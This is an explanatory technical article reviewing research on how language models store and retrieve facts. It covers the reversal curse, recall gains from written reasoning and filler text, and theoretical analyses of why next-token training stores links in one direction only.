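Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its answers were right, not counting answers the grader could not mark as right or wrong. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two questions that include the article's text. This criterion is close to the recitation test for a stored fact. They count the fact as known if the model passes all four open questions, both direct and reverse. They test encoding with "thinking" (their term for reasoning that a model writes before it answers) turned off, and test knowledge with it both on and off.

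They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, including these six:

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Encoded but not known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 25.8% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 33.7% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 29.9% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 40.2% | 45.8% |
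| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 13.5% | 1.9% |

The paper reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95–98% of the facts. It gives the share they cannot recall without thinking as 25–33% in the introduction and 26–34% in the results section. The table's figures for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro match the range in the results section.

Larger models mainly do better at encoding facts. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of facts not encoded falls from about 85% to 23%, while the share encoded but not known even with thinking rises from 13% to 32%. Rarity affected Gemini 3 Pro's recall more than its encoding. The model encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Without thinking, it knew 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited. Calderon and colleagues conclude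 that the best models' main problem is now recalling facts rather than encoding them.

### How the definitions widen the gap

A fact needs one success to count as encoded and four to count as known. This difference alone would create a gap, even if all the questions were equally hard. Suppose that a model passes each question 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would then encode

1 − 0.1² = 99%

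of the facts, but know only

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

The actual effect is smaller because results are not independent. A model that answers one question about a fact correctly is more likely to answer the others correctly. The article's text also contains many more cues than a bare question.

The reverse questions account for roughly half of the facts that GPT-5 had encoded but that counted as not known. GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65% of its encoded facts, so 35% counted as not known. If Calderon and colleagues had required only the two direct questions, which it passed for 82.9%, that share would have been about 17%. The other half is hard to attribute to direction, since GPT-5 could state these facts when shown the article but not when asked directly. For some of them, it may have failed only one of the two wordings. The researchers found no significant difference between the two styles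 of wording overall, but results for individual facts could still depend on the wording.

The definition of encoding also limits what the study can show about reversal. Both encoding questions follow the order of the article, so they test only whether a model can get from the band to Paterson. If the model then fails only the reverse questions, Calderon and colleagues classify this as a recall failure, whether or not it ever stored the link from Paterson to the band. The larger models failed only the reverse questions for 40–50% of the facts they did not know, and failed in both directions for another 15–30%.

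### Direct and reverse questions about real facts

Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the open reverse questions than on the direct ones. GPT-5 passed 74% of the reverse pairs, compared with 82.9% of the direct pairs. When the questions came with four answer options, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

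Calderon and colleagues argue that models without the link in both directions should struggle with reverse questions in any format. They conclude that the models store the link in both directions and only fail to recall it. But checking each option in the forward direction also explains these results. A model that sees "Love and Money" among the options can recall the band's bassist and check whether he matches the question. The options may even make reverse questions easier than direct ones, because the right answer is often the article's title, and seeing it could help the model recall everything it learned from that article.

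On the open questions, GPT-5 scored only 9 percentage points lower in reverse, whereas the models that learned about invented celebrities failed almost completely. GPT-5's gap is probably small because WikiProfile defines direction by the order in a single article. Other pages may well introduce Bobby Paterson first and then the band. Some reverse questions also include an extra clue so that they have only one answer. For example, the question about a film that premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival also names its director, Paola Cortellesi, and a model could identify the film from her name without using the festival. GPT-5's 74% is therefore not evidence that it can reverse a fact it has read in only one order.

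Reverse questions were also harder than direct questions when the researchers included all the facts, and when they compared answers of the same type, such as people or places. The gap therefore does not seem to come from how they selected the facts. Looking only at encoded facts could have favored the direct questions, because the encoding questions have the same answers as the direct ones.

### What thinking recovers

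Models trained to think before answering recovered 40–65% of their encoded but unknown facts by thinking. They recovered a much smaller share of the facts they had not encoded, which the paper gives as 5–20% in the text and 5–15% in a figure caption. The wider range fits the paper's results for individual models, since GPT-5-mini recovered about 19%. For the best models, the percentages for unencoded facts are based on few facts, as Gemini 3 Pro had failed to encode only about 40.

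Thinking helped most on the questions that models answered worst without it. GPT-5 gained 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on facts from rarely visited pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones. Even with thinking, 11–12% of all facts remained encoded but not known in GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models.

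More varied answers could have produced some of these gains, since trying more possibilities makes a model more likely to be right at least once. But the models trained to think also became more consistent, giving the right answer in a larger share of their eight attempts. The larger Gemma 3 models, which reasoned in writing only because they were prompted to, were more often right at least once but became less consistent.

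A model that writes down a possible band can then recall that band's bassist and check the answer, as it can with a list of options. The gain on reverse questions therefore does not show that the model had already stored the reverse link.

### Recognition without reversal

Later experiments found the same gap between recognition and recall when models were asked about facts in the direction they were trained on. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on invented facts such as the cure for a made-up disease. Each fact appeared in ten wordings, and the training text included no questions. They then asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to judge whether a proposed cure was right. In their published examples, the disease comes before the cure in both the training text and the question, so naming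 the cure requires no reversal.

All the models learned to judge answers before they could produce them. For a time, they could tell right answers from wrong ones well above chance but produced almost no right answers. More training usually closed this gap, though never in the smallest Phi-4 model. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce answers collapsed, while their ability to judge answers declined more slowly and levelled off higher. A model can therefore recognise a fact but fail to recall it because it has only partly learned or partly forgotten the fact, even when the task does not involve reversing it.

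A model can also still recognise an answer that it no longer gives. Davidson and colleagues replaced the answers in their training text with new ones and continued training. The models then gave the new answers to open questions, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to judge them. Accepting an answer is therefore weak evidence that a model treats it as the current fact.

The researchers found a similar gap in commercial models. GPT-5.4 produced the right final score for basketball games from around 2013 about 50% of the time, but when the researchers proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. More reasoning effort made little difference to how often the models produced right answers, which seems to conflict with the WikiProfile results. The kind of fact may explain the difference. Writing down a band's members or city can help a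 model recall the band, but few related facts would help it recall a final score or a closing share price. The comparisons may also differ, since Calderon and colleagues turned thinking off for their baseline, while Davidson and colleagues' main examples use models set to low effort.

The models in these studies range from the Llama 2 generation of 2023 to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. Researchers controlled the order of the facts in the training text only for the small open models. Nobody outside the companies knows which facts appeared in only one order in the commercial models' training text, so readers cannot tell from those models' scores whether newer models have begun to store the reverse link.

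## How written reasoning reaches facts that direct answers miss

Once a model writes down a fact it has retrieved, that text becomes part of the prompt, and every layer can process it. Calderon and colleagues found that written reasoning also helps models recall facts that take only a single lookup. The model can use what it writes as input to a calculation, as a cue for recalling another fact, or as a guess to check, and each use implies something different about what its weights contain.

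### Stating a fact before using it

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with hints, one question asks for the luckiness score of Anya Briar Forger's major, modulo 20. The model writes "Communications" and then answers 8, because Communications has a score of 28. Getting the major from Anya's name is ordinary forward retrieval, and the model then only has to turn a word it has already written into a number. When the training questions covered 50,000 people, a model that wrote the major first answered 97.8% of these questions correctly for held-out people, compared with 33.4% for a model trained to answer directly.

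Writing also helps a model combine two stored facts. Chaudhry and colleagues taught Gemini 2.5 Flash facts about invented categories, equivalent to "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", and then trained it to reason in writing about what it had learned. It could then draw conclusions equivalent to "dogs are warm-blooded" about as well as when it had the whole training set in its prompt. It could do the same with a second set of categories that it had not practised reasoning about. Each step in this reasoning follows the direction of the training text, from dogs to mammals and from mammals to warm blood.

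### Simple questions with reasoning on and off

It is less obvious why writing should help with a question that needs no working out, such as who wrote a certain book. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so neither mode has more facts to draw on. They used 1,000 difficult factual questions from the SimpleQA-Verified benchmark and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels.

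The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question with and without reasoning and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. The advantage of reasoning persisted and often grew as k increased. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. If reasoning only helped a model choose among answers it was already likely to give, the advantage should have shrunk, because the model would eventually produce the same answers without reasoning.

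To compare simple and complex questions, the researchers averaged the relative gain over all values of k, giving more weight to larger ones:

average gain = Σ k · [(pass@k on − pass@k off) / pass@k off] / Σ k

There was no sign that written reasoning helped more on complex questions than on simple ones. The confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped, and for Gemini-2.5-Pro the interval for complex questions included zero. The test could have missed a moderate difference, since 903 of the 1,000 SimpleQA-Verified questions need only a single fact. But because so few questions need more than one step, breaking questions into steps can't account for most of the benefit.

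Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found similar gains in other models. Reasoning raised the score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 45.2% to 60.1% on trivia questions and from 24.6% to 30.7% on questions people had typed into Google. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained less than one point on each set of questions. Among Gekhman and colleagues' three models, the weaker ones gained more from reasoning, but this pattern evidently doesn't extend to very small models.

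### Filler text

Reasoning might help only because it gives the model more computation, regardless of what the reasoning says. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

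The model might also do better just because it is in reasoning mode, for example if Google trained it mostly in that mode. To test this, the researchers wrote "Let me think." only once. The longer filler did consistently better, so the amount of text matters. In one example, the question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model wrongly answered 2019 without reasoning and was also wrong with the single sentence, but it correctly answered 2018 with the long filler. Its own reasoning, which only restated the question and planned a web search, had also led to 2018.

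Filler helps only up to a point. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

Allen-Zhu and Li saw no benefit from filler in their small model, perhaps because its training had not taught it to use the extra tokens. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that extra tokens let a model get around the depth limit of a single pass. This is doubtful for filler because it adds positions but no layers. The model can still retrieve and process information at the extra positions, and draw on all of them when it answers.

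On a single attempt, filler seems to provide most of the benefit of reasoning. With its own reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered 27.9% of questions correctly on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. These figures exclude 2.5% and 3.9% of the questions, respectively. However, filler of any length did worse than real reasoning on an average weighted toward larger numbers of attempts (k), so the content of the reasoning must matter too.

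### Related facts as cues

Ma and Hewitt suggest that a model trying to recall Australia's capital might benefit from first thinking about the country's major cities and about purpose-built capitals. These facts don't imply that the answer is Canberra, but they may make that answer easier to retrieve.

Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming. To test it, they used another model to extract the facts from Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning. They removed facts that only repeated the question and any statement that revealed either the correct answer or the one the model had chosen. They gave the remaining list to the model with reasoning switched off. In a second version, they left reasoning on but replaced the original reasoning with the list. As a control for each version, they used meaningless text of similar length.

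The facts worked much better than the meaningless text in both versions. On EntityQuestions, replacing the original reasoning with the list of facts worked as well as full reasoning and used far less text. The filter allowed the answer to appear in the list as long as no statement connected it to the question, so some of the benefit could come from seeing the right name. With reasoning off, removing every fact that mentioned the answer made the list less helpful, but it still beat the control.

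One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the facts extracted from its reasoning, minus the statement naming the tenth king, and it still answered correctly. When they replaced those facts with meaningless text, it named the seventh king. A list of the first nine kings is a particularly strong cue if the model has read such lists in training, because the tenth king comes next.

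The model produces these cues itself, and some are false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 reasoning texts per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the texts with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Harder questions probably cause both more false facts and more wrong answers. For each question, the researchers therefore plotted the accuracy of answers when the text contained false facts against the accuracy when it didn't. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. The researchers take a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts go with wrong answers even when the question is the same. This evidence is fairly weak, because random error in the accuracy without false facts would also flatten the line. Even a real association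 would not show that false facts cause the errors, since poor retrieval on a particular attempt could produce both.

Using only the texts whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But identifying those texts requires a fact-checker with web search, which could often look up the answer directly.

### Checking candidates one at a time

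Reverse queries need a different method, because the model may have no link from the description to the name. The model can propose names and check each one with a forward query, recalling what that person did and comparing it with the description.

Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this with Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. Another model first wrote a few examples of reasoning, following instructions to recall only facts about the person it was considering. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward Gemini for right answers. They tested it on 30 celebrities whose names had always come before their descriptions in training and had never been the right answer in the reasoning exercises.

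In one successful case, the model had to name the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It recalled people one at a time, including Cassidy Hammond, an architect, and Tessa Montgomery, who raced hoverboards. After more than 20 people, it reached Dominic Mullins, whose description matched. It then considered several others, including a free-diver who had reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench, but kept Mullins as its answer.

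The chance of success is roughly

P(right answer) = P(the model proposes the right name) × P(it then chooses that name)

Either step can fail. If the model never produces the right name, it can't check it. Training the model to produce random names from the dataset helped here, as did having only 120 names. A full search of the 100,000 people in the bioS data, at 20 tokens per person, would take two million tokens unless the model could narrow down the candidates first.

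Checking is also unreliable. In the Mullins example, the model credited two people with writing the same mystery series and two others with discovering the same lost city, so it probably recalled some of these facts incorrectly. The trained model scored well above chance and did better with more attempts, but its accuracy on a single attempt stayed low.

### Verse numbers and repeated phrases

Proposing candidates is impractical when the missing item is a line of text, because a vocabulary of v tokens allows vᵏ different lines of k tokens. GPT-4 could almost never produce the sentence before a given one in *Pride and Prejudice*, but it could often find the preceding verse in the Bible. Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that it first wrote the number of the given verse, such as 9:5, then subtracted one to get 9:4 and recalled the verse with that number.

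This works only if the training data include text where the number follows the verse, so the model can get from a verse to its number, and text where the number comes first, so it can get from a number to its verse. Bibles on the web have both arrangements. If the number always came first, finding it from the verse would be a reverse query. The numbers also have to be consecutive, and subtraction alone doesn't work for the first verse of a chapter, where the model would need to know how many verses the previous chapter has. Allen-Zhu and Li don't count this as true inverse search, because both lookups follow an order found in the training text. They suggest adding line numbers to important documents so that models can use the same method.

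Repeated phrases can have a similar effect. In *RECALL*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on sequences such as 79, 155, 264, 79. Given 264, it could produce 79 and then 155, although 155 came before 264 in training. The number 79 links the end of the sequence back to its start because it appears in both places. This failed when another training sequence continued differently after 264 and 79, because the model then produced that continuation instead.

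Famous texts often have such links. The phrase "Star-Spangled Banner" appears 73 times in the Wikipedia article on the American national anthem. When Nwadike and colleagues asked GPT-4 and other models for the line before a given line of the anthem, the models failed, even when prompted to reason step by step. The researchers then asked for the lines surrounding the given one, and afterwards told the model to find the preceding line in what it had just written. With GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, this worked for all the well-known poems, speeches and nursery rhymes they tested.

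The success of this method doesn't show that repeated phrases are responsible, because the model may instead recognise the anthem and recite the passage forwards. Either way, it needs some way to get from the given line to an earlier point in the text. The researchers acknowledge that tracing an answer to particular phrases in the training data would take further work.

### What a right answer reveals about the weights

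When a question follows the order of the training text and the answer is hard to guess, a correct answer after written reasoning is good evidence that the weights already contained the fact. If the model failed to answer directly, it may just have had too weak a cue or too little computation to retrieve the fact.

Training can also make facts easier to retrieve without written reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved direct answers by about 27% in relative terms, averaged over three model families and three sets of questions. The test questions shared no facts with the training questions, so the training had not just taught the models the answers. When Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning on a model that reasons in writing, its score on trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, but its reasoning did not look consistently better, and often the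 model just reached the right answer sooner.

A correct answer to a reverse query after reasoning shows only that the model has some way to reach the name. To find Dominic Mullins, the model needs a way to produce his name and a forward link from that name to the Kraken, but it doesn't need a link from the Kraken to Mullins. If its weights contained even a weak reverse link, his name should tend to come up early when the model lists candidates. Chaudhry and colleagues don't report how early the right names appeared, but in their example the model went through an architect, a journalist and a geologist before it got to Mullins, a diver.

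## Why next-token training stores one direction

Gemini had to go through more than 20 invented people before it reached the right diver, apparently because its training had never created the link it needed. A calculation with a vocabulary of four tokens shows how a model can learn a fact perfectly in one direction without learning it at all in the other.

### One training step with four tokens

Suppose the tokens are a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂, and a₁ belongs with b₁ as a name belongs with a description. The model sees one token and predicts the next. It consists of a single 4 × 4 matrix W, in which W[y, x] is the score for output y after input x, so rows stand for outputs and columns for inputs. The input tokens are one-hot vectors, meaning that each has a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying W by the vector for a₁ therefore just picks out the column for a₁. The softmax function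 turns the scores in that column into probabilities:

p(y | a₁) = exp(W[y, a₁]) / Σᵥ exp(W[v, a₁])

The training text is "a₁ b₁". Ordinary next-token training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which here is −log p(b₁ | a₁). The gradient gives the rate at which this loss changes with each entry of W:

- for W[b₁, a₁], it is p(b₁ | a₁) − 1, which is negative
- for the other three entries in column a₁, it is p(y | a₁), which is positive
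- for all 12 entries in the other columns, it is 0

Training moves each entry in the direction opposite to its gradient. If W starts with zeros everywhere, every token has a probability of 25%, and one step of size 1 gives this matrix:

| Output | Input a₁ | Input a₂ | Input b₁ | Input b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b₁ | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b₂ | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

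The probability of b₁ after a₁ has risen from 25% to about 48%, and more steps will bring it close to 100%. But if the input is b₁, the model uses the third column, which still contains only zeros, so the probability of a₁ stays at 25% however long training lasts. Adding the text "a₂ b₂" fills the second column and leaves the last two unchanged.

The reverse fact would need a high value in W[a₁, b₁]. Training can change that entry only when the model has to predict what follows b₁. In real text, a word other than a₁ usually follows b₁.

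Berglund and colleagues sketched this explanation in 2023. An update on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A. The same update could usefully add information about A to the representation of B, but they call the gradient "myopic" because it depends only on how well the model predicts B from A now. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model is instead trained to fill in a hidden A in "A is B", the gradient does strengthen the entry that leads from B to A, because B is then the input.

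### Tokens that overlap

The four tokens share no weights, which makes the example extreme. Real models represent tokens as vectors that overlap somewhat, so an update for one token could also affect another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues proved in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) that a small overlap doesn't help a model learn the reverse direction.

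They first analysed a bilinear model, which scores output y after input x as xᵀΘy. The tokens x and y are fixed random vectors with d dimensions, and training adjusts the matrix Θ. If the vectors were one-hot, Θ would be the table above with its rows and columns swapped. The training data contain n pairs, such as authors and their books, and all but one appear in both orders. The remaining pair appears only as x₁ followed by y₁, and the test is whether the model can predict x₁ from y₁.

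A training step on that pair changes its reverse score in proportion to the overlap between x₁ and y₁, meaning their dot product. For random vectors, the typical size of this overlap is 1/√d, or about 0.04 with 768 dimensions. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, at every point in training

(reverse loss / initial reverse loss) ≥ (training loss / initial training loss)^ε

Here ε can be any number between 0 and 1 if d is large enough. If ε is 0.01 and the training loss falls to a thousandth of its initial value, the reverse loss is still at least 93% of its initial value. The proof needs d to grow as a polynomial in the number of tokens and in 1/ε, but in the experiments d only had to be on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

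The result also covers fine-tuning. Even if a model starts with a Θ that already captures the reversibility of earlier pairs, it will still fail to reverse a new pair whose probabilities start out roughly uniform.

### A one-layer transformer and a deep one

For transformers, Zhu and colleagues used three-token sentences, "A → B" and "B ← A", where the two arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. They assumed that each entity is a single token, that the weights start at zero, and that training updates the weights after each sentence. Under these assumptions, the probability that a one-layer transformer assigns to the right answer approaches 1 for sentences in the training data. For the missing reverse sentences, it never exceeds 1/M, the probability of a uniform guess from a vocabulary of M tokens.

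The proof also assumes that the last token of the prompt, the arrow, doesn't attend to itself, so the prediction depends only on the entity before it. This assumption makes the proof much easier. It also makes the result less surprising, because a model that can't tell "B ←" from "B →" can't learn that the arrows are inverses from the pairs it sees in both orders.

An ordinary transformer has no such restriction, so the experiment is more informative. Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model on 200 pairs. In the training data, 140 pairs appeared in both orders and 60 in only one. Averaged over ten runs, the model learned its training sentences almost perfectly, but its predictions for the 60 sentences left out of training were no better than a uniform guess.

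They then gave the trained model a single entity and looked at its score for the partner. The scores were high for every direction that had appeared in training and close to zero for those that hadn't. The 24-layer network had learned much the same pattern as the 4 × 4 matrix.

The same reasoning applies when a model has to chain facts. Zhu and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer trained separately on "A → B" and "B → C" can't go directly from A to C, because neither sentence trains the weights that lead from A to C.

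### The same matrix as a product of two

The proofs of Zhu and colleagues treat the scores as one matrix whose entries training adjusts directly. In a transformer, the attention layer computes them with two matrices, an output matrix O and a value matrix V, and the scores depend on their product:

W = OVᵀ

If O and V are large enough, their product can equal any W, so both versions can represent the same functions. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that training still leads the two versions to different solutions.

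In the task, a one-layer model learns one fact about each of 80 people, such as the city where they live. Four people live in each of 20 cities. For one person in each city, the model also learns a second fact, such as the language that person speaks. Both versions of the model learned all of these facts perfectly, but only the version with two matrices could then give the language of the other three people in each city.

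After the model gets every training example right, its weights keep growing because larger weights can always lower the cross-entropy loss a little further. The difference arises from the direction in which they grow, which tends towards that of the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The margin is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one.

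The measure of size depends on how the model represents the matrix. With a single matrix W, training favours a small Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A nonzero entry that doesn't help fit any training example only increases this norm, so it goes to zero.

With two matrices, training favours a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. These numbers measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one another has only one singular value above zero. The nuclear norm is connected to the two factors by

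‖W‖⁎ = the minimum of ½(‖O‖² + ‖V‖²) over all O and V with OVᵀ = W

where the norms on the right are Frobenius norms. Because the nuclear norm depends on how similar the columns are, a matrix can become cheaper when an unused entry is filled in.

The proof shows that any direction the weights settle into satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum of the two-matrix problem. That problem isn't convex, so a direction can satisfy these conditions without being the minimum, and the theory doesn't guarantee that actual training finds the minimum.

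### Adding "A is A"

Factorised weights alone don't remove the reversal curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that the curse persists under forward-only training, and that it disappears in their model if the training data also contain statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call the identity bridge. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) had introduced the idea in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* to help models chain two facts.

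Ma and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer with N pairs of entities, where N is at least 2. Each aᵢ has exactly one partner bᵢ. Every entity is a single one-hot token, and attention always gives equal weight to the entity and the relation in the prompt, so the scores are

scores = ½W(entity vector) + ½W(relation vector)

They also assumed that the problem of finding the smallest weights has only one solution. Under these assumptions, a model trained only on forward facts has a reverse margin of exactly zero, which means it gives every a the same score when asked for the partner of b₁. Adding identity statements for all the entities to the training data makes the margin positive, so the correct a₁ scores higher than every other entity.

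A single pair is enough to see why. Let the rows stand for the outputs a and b, and the columns for the inputs a and b. The forward fact needs a 1 in the lower left corner, and x is the reverse entry:

[[0, x], [1, 0]]

The singular values are 1 and |x|, so the nuclear norm is 1 + |x|. Any reverse link makes the matrix more expensive, and the cheapest choice is x = 0. The identity statements put a 1 in the two entries that lead from each entity to itself:

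[[1, x], [1, 1]]

The norm is now √5 (about 2.236) when x = 0 and 2 when x = 1, so including the reverse entry lowers it. For x between 0 and 1, the norm is √(4 + (1 − x)²), which falls as x rises. For x above 1, it is 1 + x.

| Reverse entry x | Nuclear norm, forward fact only | Nuclear norm, with identity entries | Frobenius norm, with identity entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 2.236 | 1.732 |
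| 0.5 | 1.500 | 2.062 | 1.803 |
| 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 1.5 | 2.500 | 2.500 | 2.291 |

The last column shows that a model with a single matrix would still leave the reverse entry at zero, even with the identity statements.

The example simplifies the paper's margin constraints by fixing three entries at exactly 1. The theorems instead constrain differences between scores and include the relation's contribution. The example still reflects the paper's proof, in which a 2 × 2 block of this kind contributes N − 1 times to the norm that Ma and colleagues minimise.

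The two factors also offer a more intuitive explanation, because each entry of W is a dot product between an output vector and an input vector. The forward fact pulls the input vector of a towards the output vector of b. The statements "a is a" and "b is b" pull the input vectors of a and b towards their own output vectors. With small weights, the easiest way to satisfy all three is to make the four vectors similar. The input vector of b then also resembles the output vector of a, which creates the reverse link. Without the identity statements, nothing pulls the input vector of b towards any output vector.

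*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a similar result for chains of two facts. In its simplified setting, the model can chain the facts only if the representations of the two linked entities are aligned. Identity statements align these representations, which otherwise stay nearly perpendicular.

Ma and colleagues checked their theory by training one-layer transformers on ten pairs. Models trained only on forward facts did not improve on the reverse test, while those also trained on identity statements got every reversal right. In both cases, the final weights matched the pattern the theory predicted.

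### Is "wife" the opposite of "husband"?

The theorem about identity statements depends on Ma and colleagues' assumption that the vector for a reverse relation is the negative of the vector for the forward relation, and that the vector for the identity relation is zero.

Without this assumption, the reverse relation could have a separate vector that training never changed and that added nothing to the scores. The model would then score answers to "Who is Bob's wife?" exactly as it scores answers to "What is Bob's name?", which it has learned to answer with "Bob". The reverse entry puts Alice ahead of the other wives, but the model must also favour wives over husbands. Training makes the forward relation favour husbands, because they are always the right answers to forward questions, so its negative favours wives even though the model has never seen a question asking for someone's wife.

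The theorem about forward-only training doesn't need this assumption. It compares the scores of different wives, and the relation affects all of them equally.

Ma and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing to older work on word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Dai (2020), in *Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result*, examined what follows if every relation is a fixed difference between word vectors. Following one relation after another then means adding their vectors, so the identity relation must have a zero vector and an inverse must have the negative of the original relation's vector, as Ma and colleagues assume. But Dai proved that some relations can't work this way. Going forward one day of the week seven times leads back to the same day, so seven copies of that relation's vector must add up to zero, which is only possible if the vector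 is zero. A relation that is its own inverse, such as "friend of", must also have a zero vector, because its vector has to equal its own negative. The model then couldn't distinguish a person's friend from the person.

The analogy with word vectors is also rather loose. The difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" relates two entities, whereas the theorem requires the vector for "wife" to be the negative of the vector for "husband". These words appear in similar contexts, so their vectors are likely to be similar.

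Studies of language models give the assumption little general support. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared ways of approximating how models get from a subject to its attribute, and adding a fixed vector performed poorly. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained transformers on family trees and found fixed offsets only for husband and wife. Matrices described the relations better in the models that could reverse them. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), Cao, Yamada and colleagues trained probes on word relations, such as the one between a category and its members, and found that the models encoded the properties of asymmetric relations only moderately well.

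Ma and colleagues use a weaker version of the assumption, which only requires the identity vector to lie halfway between the forward and reverse vectors. They prove that the reversal task is then equivalent to a task like the one with cities and languages. One special case is when the forward and reverse vectors are opposites and the identity vector is zero.

Requiring each entity to have exactly one partner is a separate restriction. A parent can have several children, so "parent" and "child" are not strict inverses. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) tested whether language models that learn statements such as "Dana's parent is Ines" also learn that Ines's child is Dana. The models did not learn this with either phrasing of the training text.

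### A pretrained model with 100 couples

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They randomly paired real first names into 100 couples and tested whether the model could name the wife when given the husband. The training text never put a husband's name before his wife's.

They compared three kinds of training data:

| Training data | Statements about one couple | Result on "the wife of Bob" |
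|---|---|---|
| Forward facts only | The husband of Alice is Bob | About 0% |
| Plain identity statements added | The husband of Alice is Bob; the name of Alice is Alice; the name of Bob is Bob | Never learned to reverse |
| Rewritten statements | The name of Alice's husband is Bob (six copies); the wife of Alice's husband is Alice; the name of Bob is Bob | About 50% |

A second task with parents and children, also paired one to one, gave similar results for the first and third kinds of data. Picking one of the 100 wives at random would give the right answer 1% of the time, so 50% is a large improvement. The 50% figure comes from the best settings in a search over learning rates and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Ma and colleagues give the success rate as 40% in the abstract on the ICLR conference website.

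The plain "A is A" statements from the theorem failed in the pretrained model. When asked for Bob's wife, the model trained on them eventually answered "Bob" about 60% of the time. The theory predicts this error if "wife" doesn't act as the opposite of "husband".

Pretrained models may also have an easier way to learn identity statements. Lin and colleagues tested checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2 and found that models learn during pretraining to repeat a given token. If a model can already copy any name from its prompt by attention, training on "The name of Alice is Alice" does little to change the weights specific to Alice. In the one-layer theory, attention is fixed and the matrix W has to learn to copy each name separately.

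The rewritten statements don't rely on the assumption about opposite vectors, because they train the model to give a wife as the answer. Reversal then takes the same form as the task with cities and languages. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share a name, just as two people may live in the same city. The model learns who the wife of "Alice's husband" is and extends this to Bob. No training statement contains both "wife" and "Bob", so the model still has to make that connection itself.

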